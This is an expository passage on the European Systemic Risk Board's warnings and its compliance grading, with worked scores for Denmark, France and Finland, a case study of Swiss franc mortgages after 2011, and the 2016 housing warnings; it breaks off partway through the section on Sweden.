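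Publishing an alert about an AI model can also help attackers. Security researchers who find a flaw in software often give the maker 90 days to repair it before they tell the public, almost exactly the delay the ESRB allowed in 2019, because a detailed announcement on the first day would give criminals instructions. But in its 2026 warning, the ESRB says that advanced AI models can turn a flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, a job that used to take human experts days or weeks. If attackers can find the flaw themselves, a long silence mainly keeps the potential victims uninformed. A short public notice without technical details is one way to reduce both risks.

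### Warnings that stayed secret

Outsiders know of two warnings that the ESRB did not publish at the time. In July and September 2011, during the euro-area debt crisis, it sent them confidentially by letter to heads of state and finance ministers. The September letter pointed to the systemic nature of the crisis. Constâncio and colleagues disclosed this in their 2013 review. They explained that the ESRB had limited its use of warnings, especially public ones, because markets were already uncertain and it feared making things worse or repeating what other institutions were saying.

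According to the stress-test models, this was the situation in which a general alarm required the most care. Many investors already doubted the banks, and a public statement confirming their fears could have pushed more banks below the level at which lenders would fund them. But in the same models, silence fails once confidence is low enough, so they don't prove that the ESRB was right.

In 2011, the ESRB decided against asking the Council to declare an emergency. One reason, according to Constâncio and colleagues, was that markets might become more volatile if they found out. Another was uncertainty about what extra powers the declaration would bring. The possibility of a leak can thus discourage an institution from using even a confidential procedure.

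Later official accounts make the 2011 letters easy to miss. An official text of December 2022, distributed by Publicnow (2022), called that year's warning the first general warning that the ESRB had published. That is accurate, but a reader who overlooks "published" will wrongly conclude that the ESRB had never issued one before. In its 2024 review, the ESRB says that it "has issued four warnings", counting three rounds of housing warnings as one each and adding the general warning of 2022. It leaves out the 2011 letters, so an outsider can't tell from the official list whether there were other confidential warnings.

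The regulation requires the ESRB's annual report to contain the information that the General Board decides to make public, but it doesn't oblige the board to release a confidential warning once the danger has passed. The ESRB also has some influence through less formal channels. In June 2012 it wrote to EU legislators about risks in planned insurance rules, and Constâncio and colleagues thought the letter might have contributed to the legislators' decision to study the rules' impact. They suggested such alternatives for urgent cases, but a count of formal warnings doesn't include them.

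Outsiders can't reliably measure how often alerts work if they see only the published ones. Suppose a board has issued ten alerts, six published and four confidential, and governments acted on three of the published ones, a success rate of 50%. The rate for all ten would be 70% if governments also acted on every confidential alert, and 30% if they acted on none. The overall rate could be higher than the published one if private persuasion works so well that the board doesn't need to publish, or lower if ministers find confidential alerts easier to ignore.

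The same gap makes it harder to judge the ESRB's foresight. If a crisis arrives without a public warning, the experts may have missed it, or they may have confidentially warned ministers who did nothing. Voters can't tell which happened, so they don't know whether to blame the experts or the ministers.

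## Grading replies and judging explanations for inaction

After the ESRB publishes a recommendation, it publishes a grade for each addressee's reply. Outsiders can therefore learn much more about responses to public recommendations than about responses to confidential ones. But they have to read the grades with care, because an authority that does nothing can earn full marks if the ESRB accepts its reasons.

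The ESRB's *Handbook on the assessment of compliance with ESRB recommendations* (2016) describes the procedure. When the ESRB issued an earlier version, it said it would publish its assessments to give its recommendations more force, according to MLex's *European Systemic Risk Board* (2013). It was still publishing them in January 2026, when it released a second assessment of how authorities share information about foreign bank branches, according to A&O Shearman's *ESRB compliance report on collection and information-exchange for macroprudential purposes* (2026).

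### From the reply to the published grade

When experts draft a recommendation, they should also state what qualifies as compliance, how much each part will count toward the grade, and when replies are due. They also prepare a template for the replies. Only the General Board can extend the deadline, and a late reply may lower the grade.

The ESRB then forms an assessment team, mostly from the staff of its member institutions. The team reads the replies once, looking for missing information and weak justifications, and then settles the implementation standards, which spell out what earns each grade on each part of the recommendation. In 2019, for example, the ESRB asked Belgium for binding limits on mortgage borrowing. For full marks, the limits had to be legally binding and take account of Belgium's position in the economic cycle.

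A drawback of finishing the standards after reading the replies is that the team can adjust the standards to fit those replies. The criteria in the recommendation limit how far the team can go, and the General Board has to approve the standards, but it does so when it approves the grades.

At least two assessors examine each addressee. The team can grade each country on all the parts of the recommendation, grade each part across all the countries, and then compare the results. If an addressee is likely to be graded "partially compliant" or worse, or if its reasons for inaction seem insufficient, it can add information, and the team may change the grade. The report then goes to the ESRB's Advisory Technical Committee for comments and to the General Board for approval.

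The ESRB's secretariat sends the replies and the report to the Council. The Council of the European Union's *Follow-up to the ESRB Recommendation on funding of credit institutions (ESRB/2012/2)* (2017) is one such delivery, on bank funding. If the recommendation is public, the secretariat also publishes a summary with a colour-coded table of grades. The ESRB ranked the countries by compliance when it assessed replies to an April 2013 recommendation. An addressee that disagrees with its grade can ask the ESRB to attach an annex saying so.

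The process can take more than two years. Germany and Austria had until 30 June 2023 to report on recommendations that the General Board adopted in December 2021, and the ESRB published their grades in July 2024.

### What the grades mean

The Handbook has five grades for action and two for inaction.

| Grade | Meaning | Value | Range for a total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant | The addressee meets all the requirements | 1 | 0.90 to 1 |
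| Largely compliant | It meets almost all of them, and what remains is negligible | 0.75 | 0.65 to below 0.90 |
| Partially compliant | It meets the most important ones, but with shortcomings that affect how adequate the result is | 0.5 | 0.40 to below 0.65 |
| Materially non-compliant | It meets them only to a degree and leaves a significant deficiency | 0.25 | 0.15 to below 0.40 |
| Non-compliant | It meets almost none of them, even if it has taken some steps | 0 | Below 0.15 |
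| Inaction sufficiently explained | It has not acted but gives a complete, well-reasoned explanation | 1 | 0.65 to 1 |
| Inaction insufficiently explained | It has not acted, and its explanation does not justify this | 0 | Below 0.65 |

The team grades each part of a recommendation, converts the grades to numbers and takes a weighted average. It then uses the last column to turn that average back into a grade.

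The ESRB scores an accepted explanation the same as full compliance. This fits the duty to act or explain, because a lower score would penalise an addressee for choosing to explain. But the overall grade may not show the difference between acting and explaining. In its housing assessments, the ESRB gives an overall grade of "sufficiently explained" only to an addressee that has taken no action. A country that acts on one part of a recommendation and has good reasons for not acting on three others can be graded "fully compliant".

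The grades also depend on proportionality, meaning that a response should match the size and nature of the risk. Suppose the ESRB asks two countries to limit mortgages relative to the value of the home. In one, 5% of new loans exceed 90% of the home's value and prices are flat. In the other, 40% of new loans do, and prices are rising by 10% a year. A mild limit with many exemptions may be enough in the first country and far too weak in the second. The team may also consider the addressee's legal powers.

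Proportionality is also a separate item in the housing assessments' scores. For the ESRB's *Summary compliance report* (March 2021), which covers the 2019 recommendations to six countries, the team gave two-thirds of the weight to the content of a measure and one-sixth each to proportionality and reporting. An addressee earns full marks for proportionality if there is no evidence that it acted disproportionately, so one that does nothing is likely to earn them.

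A country that ignores a recommendation and gives a bad reason can still get a third of the marks by returning a complete form on time. That earns it the second-lowest grade, "materially non-compliant". For the ESRB's *Compliance report* (2024) on Germany and Austria, the team raised the weight of content to three-quarters. Under that weighting, the same country would score 0.25 and get the same grade.

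### One grade worked through

The 2019 recommendation to Denmark had four parts. The ESRB asked for higher capital requirements for banks (part A) and close monitoring of the housing market (B1). If the monitoring showed growing danger, Denmark was also supposed to tighten its limits on borrowers (B2) and raise the minimum down payment (B3). Part A counted for half of the grade, and each of the other parts counted for a sixth.

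Denmark had decided to raise a capital buffer but cancelled the increase when the pandemic began. The team accepted this as a reason for not acting, along with the reasons given for B2 and B3. It graded the monitoring as largely rather than fully compliant, mainly because recent data were missing. If proportionality and reporting received full marks, the monitoring scores 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 0.833, and each of the other parts scores 1.

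| Part | Weight | Score | Contribution | Contribution if the team rejects the explanation for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: capital requirements | 1/2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| B1: monitoring | 1/6 | 0.833 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| B2: limits on borrowers | 1/6 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| B3: down payment | 1/6 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Total (before rounding) | | | 0.972 | 0.639 |

Denmark's score of 0.97 makes it fully compliant, although it carried out only one of the four parts. If the team had rejected the explanation for part A and changed nothing else, Denmark would have scored 0.64 and been partially compliant, which is two grades lower.

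Grades also depend on the thresholds, and the published figures do not always fit them. The Netherlands had two parts of equal weight, and the ESRB accepted its explanation for one and rejected its explanation for the other. On the same assumption, its total is 0.667, which is largely compliant according to the printed table, but the ESRB graded it partially compliant. The team may have used a threshold of 0.67, as it did in another report that year, or it may have lowered the score for reporting or proportionality. In the 2024 report, the grades for one part of Germany's recommendation average 0.89, but the ESRB called that part fully compliant. Germany's overall grade would have been the same either way.

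### Grading a technical task

Assessors can grade a reply more easily when they can count what the addressee has done. In 2016 the ESRB recommended that national authorities collect comparable data on property markets, such as the size of new mortgages relative to borrowers' incomes. The ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (June 2021) on closing real estate data gaps covers 31 countries' replies on home loans.

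Some of the standards are percentages, so two assessors from different countries should reach the same grade. An authority gets the top grade for method if it calculates at least 95% of its available indicators in the recommended way. From 80% to 95% it is largely compliant, from 50% to 80% partially compliant, and from 20% to 50% materially non-compliant. An authority with 25 available indicators would get the top grade for calculating 24 of them that way, the second for 22 and the third for 15.

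Choosing the weights still requires judgement. The team gave 40% to having a system for monitoring risk and 60% to the data. France earned the top grade for its system but was only partially compliant on the data. The top of the partially compliant range is 0.67, so France's total was at most 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.80, and the ESRB graded it largely compliant overall. That is generous for a recommendation meant to close data gaps. The team also gave credit for indicators that authorities did not yet have but planned to collect.

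Twenty-one authorities were fully compliant and ten largely compliant. The same recommendation asked the European Commission to propose a law on commercial property data, which also had large gaps. The Commission did so in 2025, nine years after the original recommendation, and cited the ESRB's request in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)100* (2025).

### How a compliance rate changes with the counting

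The six housing recommendations that the ESRB assessed in March 2021 had 17 parts due for a reply. The countries acted on seven of them. The assessment team accepted the explanations for inaction on eight, rejected one and left one part ungraded. The compliance rate for the 16 graded parts depends on how the eight accepted explanations are counted.

| Treatment of accepted inaction | Calculation | Compliance rate |
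|---|---|---|
| It counts as compliance | 15 of 16 | 94% |
| It is left out of the count | 7 of 8 | 88% |
| It counts as a part not carried out | 7 of 16 | 44% |

All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. The first is the share of parts on which the country met its legal duty to act or explain. The last is the share on which it did at least some of what the ESRB asked for. Even 44% is a lenient count, because two of the seven actions were only partially compliant. Without them the rate is 31%.

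The middle figure can mislead most easily, since it rises when countries replace weak action with an acceptable explanation for inaction. Finland took both of the partially compliant actions. If it had done nothing on those two parts and explained why well, the rate of full or large compliance among the remaining parts would have risen from five in eight to five in six, even though less had been done.

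The ESRB helpfully warned in its summary that the high grades rested on only seven actions. Less helpfully, when a country had an accepted reason for doing nothing on part of a recommendation, the detailed table labelled that part "fully compliant" and marked the inaction with a colour. In 2024 the ESRB labelled such parts "sufficiently explained", which is much clearer.

Grading authorities only on whether they acted can also be unfair. In the data-gaps assessment, eight of the 31 authorities separately monitored buy-to-let loans, which landlords use to buy homes they will rent out. The other 23 said such loans were too rare in their countries to matter. If that is true, they had no need to monitor them separately.

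### When a reason is good enough

The Handbook names one ground for accepting inaction, which is that part of the recommendation may address a risk that does not affect the addressee. This is a good reason if the addressee can prove it, since a supervisor in a country with very little buy-to-let lending should spend its time on other things. But the proof requires data, which a country may lack because it has neglected the problem. Of the 23 authorities that dismissed buy-to-let lending, one had not given the team enough information to support its claim.

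Germany's reply on income-based lending limits shows the difficulty. The ESRB had asked for such limits if Germany's monitoring showed a need. A German survey in 2022 found that borrowers were spending a larger share of their income on debt payments, but lenders' definitions were inconsistent. The authorities argued that the evidence was too weak to justify a limit, and the ESRB agreed. An authority can hardly set a sensible limit with unreliable figures, and new lending had already fallen sharply. Yet the team also graded Germany's monitoring as largely compliant, so the poor data did little to lower that grade and was then accepted as a reason for not setting a limit.

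An addressee may also argue that another measure already covers the risk. Austria introduced binding limits on borrowers and raised general capital buffers, and saw no need for extra capital against home loans. Limits on new borrowers don't address risky loans that banks have already made, so they can replace extra capital only if the older loans are fairly safe or the banks have enough capital to cover them. Austria supplied evidence about the older loans, and the team accepted its explanation.

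The ESRB rejected a similar argument from the Dutch government, which it had asked to lower the limit on mortgages relative to home values. The government pointed to existing protections, such as tax rules that encourage borrowers to repay within 30 years. The ESRB objected that these were already in place when it adopted the recommendation. The government had not shown that the remaining risk was as low as a tighter limit would have made it. The government also feared that a tighter limit would shut out first-time buyers, a concern the team found politically understandable but irrelevant to the risk.

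This test is sensible for a substitute measure but harsh on an honest disagreement. If the Dutch arguments were right in 2019, they were still right a year later, but the government could not satisfy the ESRB by repeating them. A government may also reasonably accept some financial risk so that more young people can buy homes. "Insufficiently explained" means that the reply did not satisfy the ESRB about financial stability, though the decision may still have been right for the country.

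The hardest excuse for inaction to judge is a lack of legal power. In 2019 the ESRB asked Finland to pass a law allowing limits on mortgages relative to borrowers' income, to use non-binding limits in the meantime, and to set binding ones once the law was in force. The law was late, partly because of the pandemic, so Finland could not set binding limits. The assessment team left that part ungraded and gave it no weight in the score. Assuming full marks for proportionality and reporting, Finland scored 0.71 and was graded largely compliant.

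If the team had instead divided the weight for limits equally between the non-binding and binding ones, and had rejected the missing law as an excuse, Finland would have scored 0.625, which is partially compliant. A fair argument against this is that Finland had already lost marks for the unfinished law, and a second deduction would have punished it twice for the same failure.

The best test of an explanation for inaction is whether the addressee could have removed the obstacle. A supervisor cannot pass a law, so the lack of one is a good reason for its inaction. But the ESRB gives its housing grades to the country as a whole, which can pass one. If the ESRB had asked only for binding limits, Finland could have offered its lack of a law as a complete explanation and perhaps earned full marks, while a country with a law and no limits would have needed a better reason. The ESRB largely avoided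 this problem for Finland, Luxembourg and later Germany by making the law a separate part of the recommendation, with its own grade.

Most of the eight explanations for inaction accepted in 2021 concerned bad timing. Tighter rules during the pandemic or the downturn that followed might have reduced lending just as households and firms needed it. That is a good reason for a delay, and the team wrote repeatedly that it expected countries to resume once the crisis was over. But an accepted delay and a permanent exemption both score 1, so each such grade needs a reassessment date. The ESRB had planned further assessments for 2022 and, in some cases, 2023.

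In one case the team seems to have found a better reason for inaction than the country gave. Finland declined to change how it measured loans against home values, saying its existing cap worked well. The team accepted the inaction, reasoning that a change could be disruptive during a downturn.

### Peers as judges

The same ten assessors worked on both 2021 reports. The chair came from the Commission and the other nine from national central banks and supervisors. Four of the nine worked for authorities in countries that received housing grades. The team that assessed Germany and Austria came from Portugal, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

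Such assessors have reasons to be lenient. They work with the people they grade, who may grade them next time. They rely mainly on what addressees report about themselves. The Handbook requires that an addressee with a low grade get a chance to argue for a higher one, but nobody has the job of arguing that a grade is too high.

ESRB assessors may not grade their own country or institution. Two of them examine each reply, and colleagues check the grades for consistency. The ESRB publishes its grading standards and the reasons for its grades, so an outsider can repeat much of the arithmetic. Under the Handbook, assessors should preferably have helped to draft the recommendation. Such assessors know what it was meant to achieve and may dislike seeing it ignored, but they may also want to report that it worked.

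The grades are high. All 31 authorities in the data-gaps assessment were at least largely compliant, as were seven of the eight countries in the two housing reports. According to JD Supra, so was every addressee in an assessment of a recommendation on capital buffers. Lenient grading could explain these results, but so could central banks recommending things that most central banks are willing to do. A fair test would be to have outside assessors grade the same replies without seeing the original grades.

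The one explanation the team rejected came from the Dutch finance ministry, which shows that peers can be strict even with a Dutch central banker on the team. The team accepted the explanation from the Dutch central bank, which had postponed a capital measure because of the pandemic. The two Dutch replies gave very different reasons, and the team also accepted explanations from ministries in Denmark and Finland, so the different Dutch outcomes are weak evidence that central bankers are kinder to other central bankers.

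In a separate 2023 assessment, the ESRB found that Germany's housing policy only partially met its criteria. It mentioned this in the same 2024 report in which it graded Germany fully compliant. Both findings can be right, because the compliance grade covers Germany's reply to the recommendation up to June 2023, and a country can give acceptable answers while its housing market remains risky.

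## Foreign-currency loans: the first recommendation, 2011

In November 2013 the ESRB graded Poland fully compliant with its first recommendation, on foreign-currency loans. Fourteen months later the Swiss franc rose by about 20% against the Polish zloty within days. More than half a million Polish homeowners had franc mortgages, according to The Jordan Times. Most of these loans were made before the recommendation, which partly explains how Poland could be graded fully compliant and still be exposed to the shock.

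### A mortgage in Swiss francs

Suppose a Polish household earns 5,000 zloty a month after tax and buys a home for 400,000 zloty. It borrows 100,000 Swiss francs when a franc costs 3.50 zloty, so it owes 350,000 zloty. Over 25 years at 3% interest, the monthly instalment is 474 francs, or 1,660 zloty.

The franc then rises by 20%, to 4.20 zloty. The household still owes 100,000 francs, but that is now 420,000 zloty, more than the home is worth. The instalment rises from 33% of the household's income to 40%. If the franc stays at 4.20, the household needs nearly six years of payments to bring its debt back to 350,000 zloty.

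A change in the interest rate can cancel the rise in the instalment or double it.

| | Franc at 3.50, interest 3% | Franc at 4.20, interest 3% | Franc at 4.20, interest 1.5% | Franc at 4.20, interest 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt (zloty) | 350,000 | 420,000 | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Monthly instalment (zloty) | 1,660 | 1,992 | 1,680 | 2,334 |

The annex to the ESRB's *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board on lending in foreign currencies* (2011) explains that Polish banks linked their rates on foreign-currency loans to market rates, which fell after 2008. Hungarian banks could set their rates as they liked, and in the same period they raised them while the forint was losing value.

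People took these loans because they were cheap. In January 2005 a franc mortgage in Hungary cost 5.1% a year and a forint mortgage 13.8%, according to *Foreign loan hangovers and macro-prudential measures in Central Eastern Europe*, a blog post from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. At those rates, the monthly instalment on a 20-year loan of 10 million forint was about 66,500 forint for the franc mortgage and 122,900 for the forint one. The franc would have had to rise by 85% against the forint to make the instalments equal. Many borrowers also expected their currency to keep gaining value, or their country to adopt the euro soon.

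The bank usually borrows francs to lend francs, so a jump in the franc does not hurt it directly. It loses money when borrowers default, and those losses can grow much faster than the franc. Suppose it has made 1,000 loans like the one above. If the franc rises by 20% and 5% of the households default, the bank loses 20,000 zloty on each home it sells, or 1 million in total. If the franc rises by 30% and 10% default, it loses 55,000 on each, or 5.5 million. The ESRB cited research showing that the total risk can be several times what a bank gets by measuring exchange-rate risk and default risk separately and adding them up.

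In April 2011 the EU countries with the largest shares of foreign-currency lending were Latvia, Lithuania, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria, Poland and Austria. Borrowers in Hungary, Poland and Austria mainly chose Swiss francs, and those in the other four chose mainly euros. At the end of 2009, according to Bruegel, foreign-currency loans equalled 47% of GDP in Hungary (31% in francs alone) and 16% in Poland (12% in francs). In Croatia, which joined the EU in 2013, they were 67% of GDP at the end of 2011, but only 10% was in francs.

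The danger also reached the banks' home countries. In 2008 investors feared that the Baltic states would devalue and that Swedish banks would lose heavily on their euro loans there. The banks struggled to borrow, and by early 2009 the Swedish state and central bank had guaranteed or lent foreign currency worth about 15% of Sweden's GDP.

### What the ESRB asked for

Latvia, Hungary and Austria had issued their own warnings about foreign-currency loans, but the ESRB concluded that such warnings did not seem to have worked. It suspected that banks expected a rescue if a risk became widespread enough. It wrote that recommendations have the same problem in theory, although national authorities believed that theirs had done some good. National limits on borrowers seemed to work better, but banks could avoid them by lending from another country.

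The General Board adopted its recommendation on 21 September 2011. It had seven parts.

| Part | Request | Addressees | Reports due |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: borrower awareness | Make banks show how a severe fall in the home currency and a rise in foreign interest rates would affect instalments; encourage them to offer equivalent loans in the home currency | National supervisors and member states | June and December 2012 |
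| B: creditworthiness | Monitor and limit the lending; allow it only to borrowers who could withstand such shocks; consider stricter limits relative to income and home value | National supervisors | December 2012 |
| C: credit growth | Check whether the loans are driving excessive credit growth overall, and tighten the rules if so | National supervisors | December 2012 |
| D: banks' risk management | Issue guidelines on pricing the risk and setting capital aside for it | National supervisors | June and December 2012 |
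| E: capital | Require banks to hold enough capital for these loans; issue EU guidelines on how much | National supervisors; the EBA for the guidelines | December 2012; EBA guidelines by December 2013 |
| F: liquidity and funding | Monitor how banks fund the loans, and consider limits before the risks become excessive | National supervisors | December 2012 |
| G: foreign banks | Apply the borrower's country's rules to banks that lend there from abroad or through branches | National supervisors | December 2012 |

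Of the recommendation's parts, part G most needed a European body. Suppose Hungary limits franc mortgages to 60% of a home's value. The Hungarian supervisor cannot enforce that limit on an Austrian bank that lends to a Hungarian directly from Vienna. Under part G, the Austrian supervisor would hold the bank to the same limit.

All the parts except F concerned only borrowers who had neither income in the foreign currency nor a contract that protected them against exchange-rate changes. A country with few foreign-currency loans could do less on parts B to F. The ESRB did not allow this for A and G because it wanted some protection in place before a boom began.

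A supervisor could use parts A, B and C to limit new loans. Parts D, E and F could also help with existing loans by making banks better able to absorb the losses. But the ESRB did not ask anyone to change the terms of households' existing loans.

### How the countries scored

The first assessment (ESRB, 2013) covered 27 countries, and the update (ESRB, 2015) added Croatia and the EBA. Of the 28 countries, 13 were fully compliant: Austria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Spain. Another 14 were largely compliant, and Bulgaria was partially compliant. The EBA was also fully compliant.

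The grades for each part show how much of this success consisted of accepted excuses.

| Part | Fully or largely carried out | Partially carried out | Inaction excused | Inaction not excused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 15 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| C | 15 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| D | 15 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| E (national supervisors) | 13 | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| F | 22 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| G | 6 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
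| Total | 103 | 5 | 85 | 3 |

The ESRB excused 85 of 196 possible responses (43%), usually because the country had very little foreign-currency lending. The number may be 86, because the ESRB contradicted itself about Greece on part F. It excused the Netherlands and Finland on every part and graded both largely compliant, but it excused Slovakia on every part except A and graded it fully compliant. It gave extra weight to each country's weakest spots, which may explain the difference.

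The ESRB's assessment of Part A is more puzzling. A low level of lending was not supposed to count as an excuse, yet the ESRB excused nine countries without giving their reasons. One was Latvia, which had the highest share of foreign-currency lending in the EU. France failed. It had argued that its borrowers took so few foreign-currency loans that they must already have good alternatives in euros. The ESRB wrote in 2013 that this was "most probably true" but that it wanted a more active stance. It dropped the remark from the 2015 version.

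The most exposed countries had less room for excuses and mostly acted.

| Country | Main foreign currency | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | Euro | Excused | Largely | Fully | Largely | Largely | Fully | Excused | Largely |
| Lithuania | Euro | Largely | Largely | Fully | Fully | Partially | Largely | Excused | Largely |
| Hungary | Franc | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully | Partially | Fully | Excused | Largely |
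| Romania | Euro | Largely | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Bulgaria | Euro | Partially | Partially | Excused | Partially | Largely | Fully | Excused | Partially |
| Poland | Franc | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully | Excused | Fully |
| Austria | Franc | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Croatia | Euro | Fully | Largely | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully | Excused | Fully |

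Bulgaria had fixed its currency to the euro and refused to treat the euro as foreign. Its rules for other currencies met the ESRB's standard. Lithuania, which also had a fixed rate, made the same argument about capital. Hungary said its ordinary reviews of banks already covered the risk, but the ESRB wanted a separate capital charge because the country had so many foreign-currency loans.

Only six countries complied with part G, which was meant to stop banks from getting around national rules, and Belgium and Denmark failed. The ESRB blamed the poor results on its own design and left this part out of the overall grades. It had asked supervisors to inform one another directly, with no central place to post their rules, which could mean 378 separate channels among 28 countries. Leaving part G out was fair to the addressees, but it made the overall grades look better.

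### The franc's jump in January 2015

The Swiss National Bank held the franc down against the euro until 15 January 2015, when it stopped without notice. The zloty lost 15% of its value against the franc that day, according to ForexLive (2015). At the end of November 2014, Polish homeowners owed the equivalent of 131 billion zloty in francs and Austrian borrowers 25 billion euros, according to Bloomberg's *Austrian, Polish Borrowers Face Franc Loan Hit Hungary Dodged*.

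Both countries had top grades. Hungary had a lower one, but its borrowers were protected from the franc's jump. Its parliament had passed a law in 2014 requiring banks to convert these loans into forint, and on 7 November it fixed the rate at 256.5 forint per franc. *Domestic retail debtors of CHF mortgages remain unaffected by the SNB's move* (Racz, 2015) reported that a franc cost 318 forint after the jump. On the remaining 10.35 billion francs of mortgages, the difference came to about 640 billion forint. Borrowers still bore the losses from the forint's earlier decline, because the conversion used the November 2014 market rate.

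The Hungarian law protected households more than anything in the ESRB's recommendation could have, and the ESRB had not asked for it. Bulgaria, which had the worst grade, kept its fixed exchange rate until it adopted the euro in January 2026. That doesn't prove the ESRB was wrong to give it a low grade, because a fixed exchange rate can hold for decades and then collapse.

The ESRB completed Croatia's assessment in the same month as the shock. The Croatian National Bank's *Some facts about loans in Swiss francs* (2015) gives the example of a 25-year home loan taken out in early 2006 for 100,000 euros, or about 739,000 kuna. By January 2015, a franc borrower had paid 527,000 kuna and, at the new exchange rate, still owed 903,000. A borrower with the same loan in euros owed 608,000.

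Croatia first made banks calculate instalments at the old exchange rate for a year, which the central bank estimated would cost them about 400 million kuna. Copying Hungary by converting franc housing loans into kuna would have been harder, because the Croatian National Bank calculated that this would use up 30% of the country's currency reserves. In September 2015 parliament instead required banks to offer conversion into euros, as if each loan had been in euros from the start. This avoided the drain on reserves and moved most of the loss to the banks. In the central bank's example, conversion would have cut the debt by about a third.

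Poland passed no such law, and borrowers went to court. Many contracts let the bank convert instalments at an exchange rate it set itself. In *Dziubak v Raiffeisen Bank International* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a Polish court could annul a whole loan if the contract could not survive without its unfair terms. In 2023 the court ruled that after an annulment the bank could reclaim the money it had lent, with interest for late repayment, but could not charge for the borrower's use of it. In 2011 the ESRB had noted that banks profited from the exchange rates they used for instalments, but it treated this as one reason why banks liked these loans and did not list lawsuits among the risks.

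Most of the disputed contracts date from the boom before 2009, so the lawsuits don't show that Poland failed to carry out part A. A borrower quoted in The Jordan Times complained that nobody had warned them and they had heard the franc was stable. Part A addressed this problem, but it could help only people who had not yet signed.

### Why the lending fell

Swiss franc lending in Hungary and Poland was growing by about 40% a year before the financial crisis. Growth fell to around zero during 2008, according to Bruegel. The ESRB did not exist until two years later, so its recommendation cannot have caused that drop.

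National rules do not explain the halt in lending growth well either. Poland told banks in 2006 to inform customers of the risks, and raised capital requirements for foreign-currency mortgages in 2007. Before 2010, Hungary only issued warnings and announced a capital rule that it never applied. Yet growth stopped in both countries at about the same time. The most likely common cause is the crisis, which frightened borrowers and made it harder for banks to obtain francs.

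The rules are more likely to have kept lending low afterwards. In 2011 the ESRB found that consumers had not fundamentally changed their view of the risk, and that in some countries the gap in interest rates made foreign-currency loans even more tempting than before. But by then Austria, Poland and Hungary had tightened their rules. Hungary banned foreign-currency mortgages for ordinary borrowers in 2010, and in July 2011 it replaced the ban with an income test that fewer than 1% of Hungarians could pass. The recommendation came after these changes, so it had little new lending left to stop in Hungary.

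The ESRB has some evidence that its recommendation contributed. Authorities in the most exposed countries told the ESRB that it had helped them enforce existing measures, and some said it had prompted new ones. Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF, issued a circular, *Lending in foreign currencies*, expressly to implement it. The EBA also issued guidelines in December 2013 in direct response. But most member states said the recommendation was not relevant to them, and those that praised it were reporting on their own work to the ESRB, which graded that work.

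The published figures cannot show whether new lending was curbed. To support its view that it had been, the ESRB showed foreign-currency loans as a share of all household loans on four dates between 2004 and 2014. That share can change for reasons unrelated to new lending. If half of a country's loans are in francs and the franc rises by 20%, the share rises to about 55% even if banks make no new loans. When Latvia adopted the euro in 2014, its euro loans stopped counting as foreign-currency loans. The share can also fall while banks are still making foreign-currency loans, if borrowers repay old ones faster.

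Monthly figures for new loans in each currency would be much more useful. The ESRB had asked for data on new loans under part B, for at least a year after the recommendation and, where available, for the three years before it. An analyst could use them to check whether lending fell further in countries that introduced new rules in response than in those that already had them. Even this comparison would be weak, because so little lending was left to reduce.

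A new credit boom would be the real test of the recommendation. In 2013 the ESRB wrote that the recommendation's effectiveness had "not yet been fully proven" and that it would need to repeat the assessment when credit recovered. By 2015 it wrote only that it might need to repeat the assessment.

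## Housing warnings of 2016 and how eight governments responded

By 2016 home lending was growing again in several EU countries. On 22 September that year, before any crash, the ESRB's General Board adopted warnings about housing in Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. These were the first warnings the ESRB made public, and it published governments' replies alongside them. Some governments agreed with the ESRB, one ministry said the warning was unjustified, and most replies listed things governments were already doing.

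### From 28 countries to eight

The ESRB and the ECB began by comparing risk indicators for all 28 member states. The ESRB's *Vulnerabilities in the EU residential real estate sector* (2016) sorts the risks into three groups, called "stretches". The collateral stretch covers house prices, including how fast they are rising and whether they are out of line with incomes and rents. The household stretch covers debt and whether borrowers could keep paying and spending in a recession. The banking stretch covers the effect on lenders. In the next round, the ESRB's *Vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sectors of the EEA countries* (2019) replaced the banking stretch with a "funding" stretch.

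Eleven countries looked worrying enough to study more closely. A task force examined features that indicators can miss, such as tax relief and the rental market, and then judged whether each country's existing policy was "appropriate", meaning the right kind of measure for the danger, and "sufficient", meaning strong enough to contain it. For example, a limit on loans relative to home values is an appropriate response to risky lending, but a limit of 100% is hardly sufficient, because it leaves no margin if prices fall. The ESRB looked about five years ahead.

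Three of the 11 countries received no warning. Estonian prices were close to their pre-crisis peak, but rising incomes had driven them up more than credit had, and the ESRB expected existing rules to be enough. Credit in Slovakia was growing rapidly, but from a low level, and the authorities were already responding. The case for a warning was stronger in Malta, where household debt was growing fast and prices had passed their pre-crisis highs. However, the ESRB saw no systemic risk there for the time being, and no legal obstacle to the authorities limiting loans quickly.

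The ESRB warned the United Kingdom but did not judge its policies. The country had voted in June to leave the EU, and the ESRB thought the housing market could either slump or start climbing again, which would call for different responses.

When the ESRB made these judgements, comparable, high-quality data on some important measures did not yet exist, according to Dierick in *Residential and commercial real estate data markets and financial stability*. The ESRB adopted its recommendation on closing those data gaps on 31 October 2016, less than six weeks after adopting the warnings. Waiting for better data would have meant years of further lending, but going ahead made the warnings easy for governments to criticise.

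### Sweden, from the figures to the verdict

Swedish house prices rose by 12% in 2015, and in June 2016 home loans were 8.7% higher than a year earlier. The average new borrower owed 406% of a year's income in 2015, up from 387% in 2014. Prices and household debt were therefore both a problem, but the banks looked safer because stress tests suggested they could survive a severe recession.

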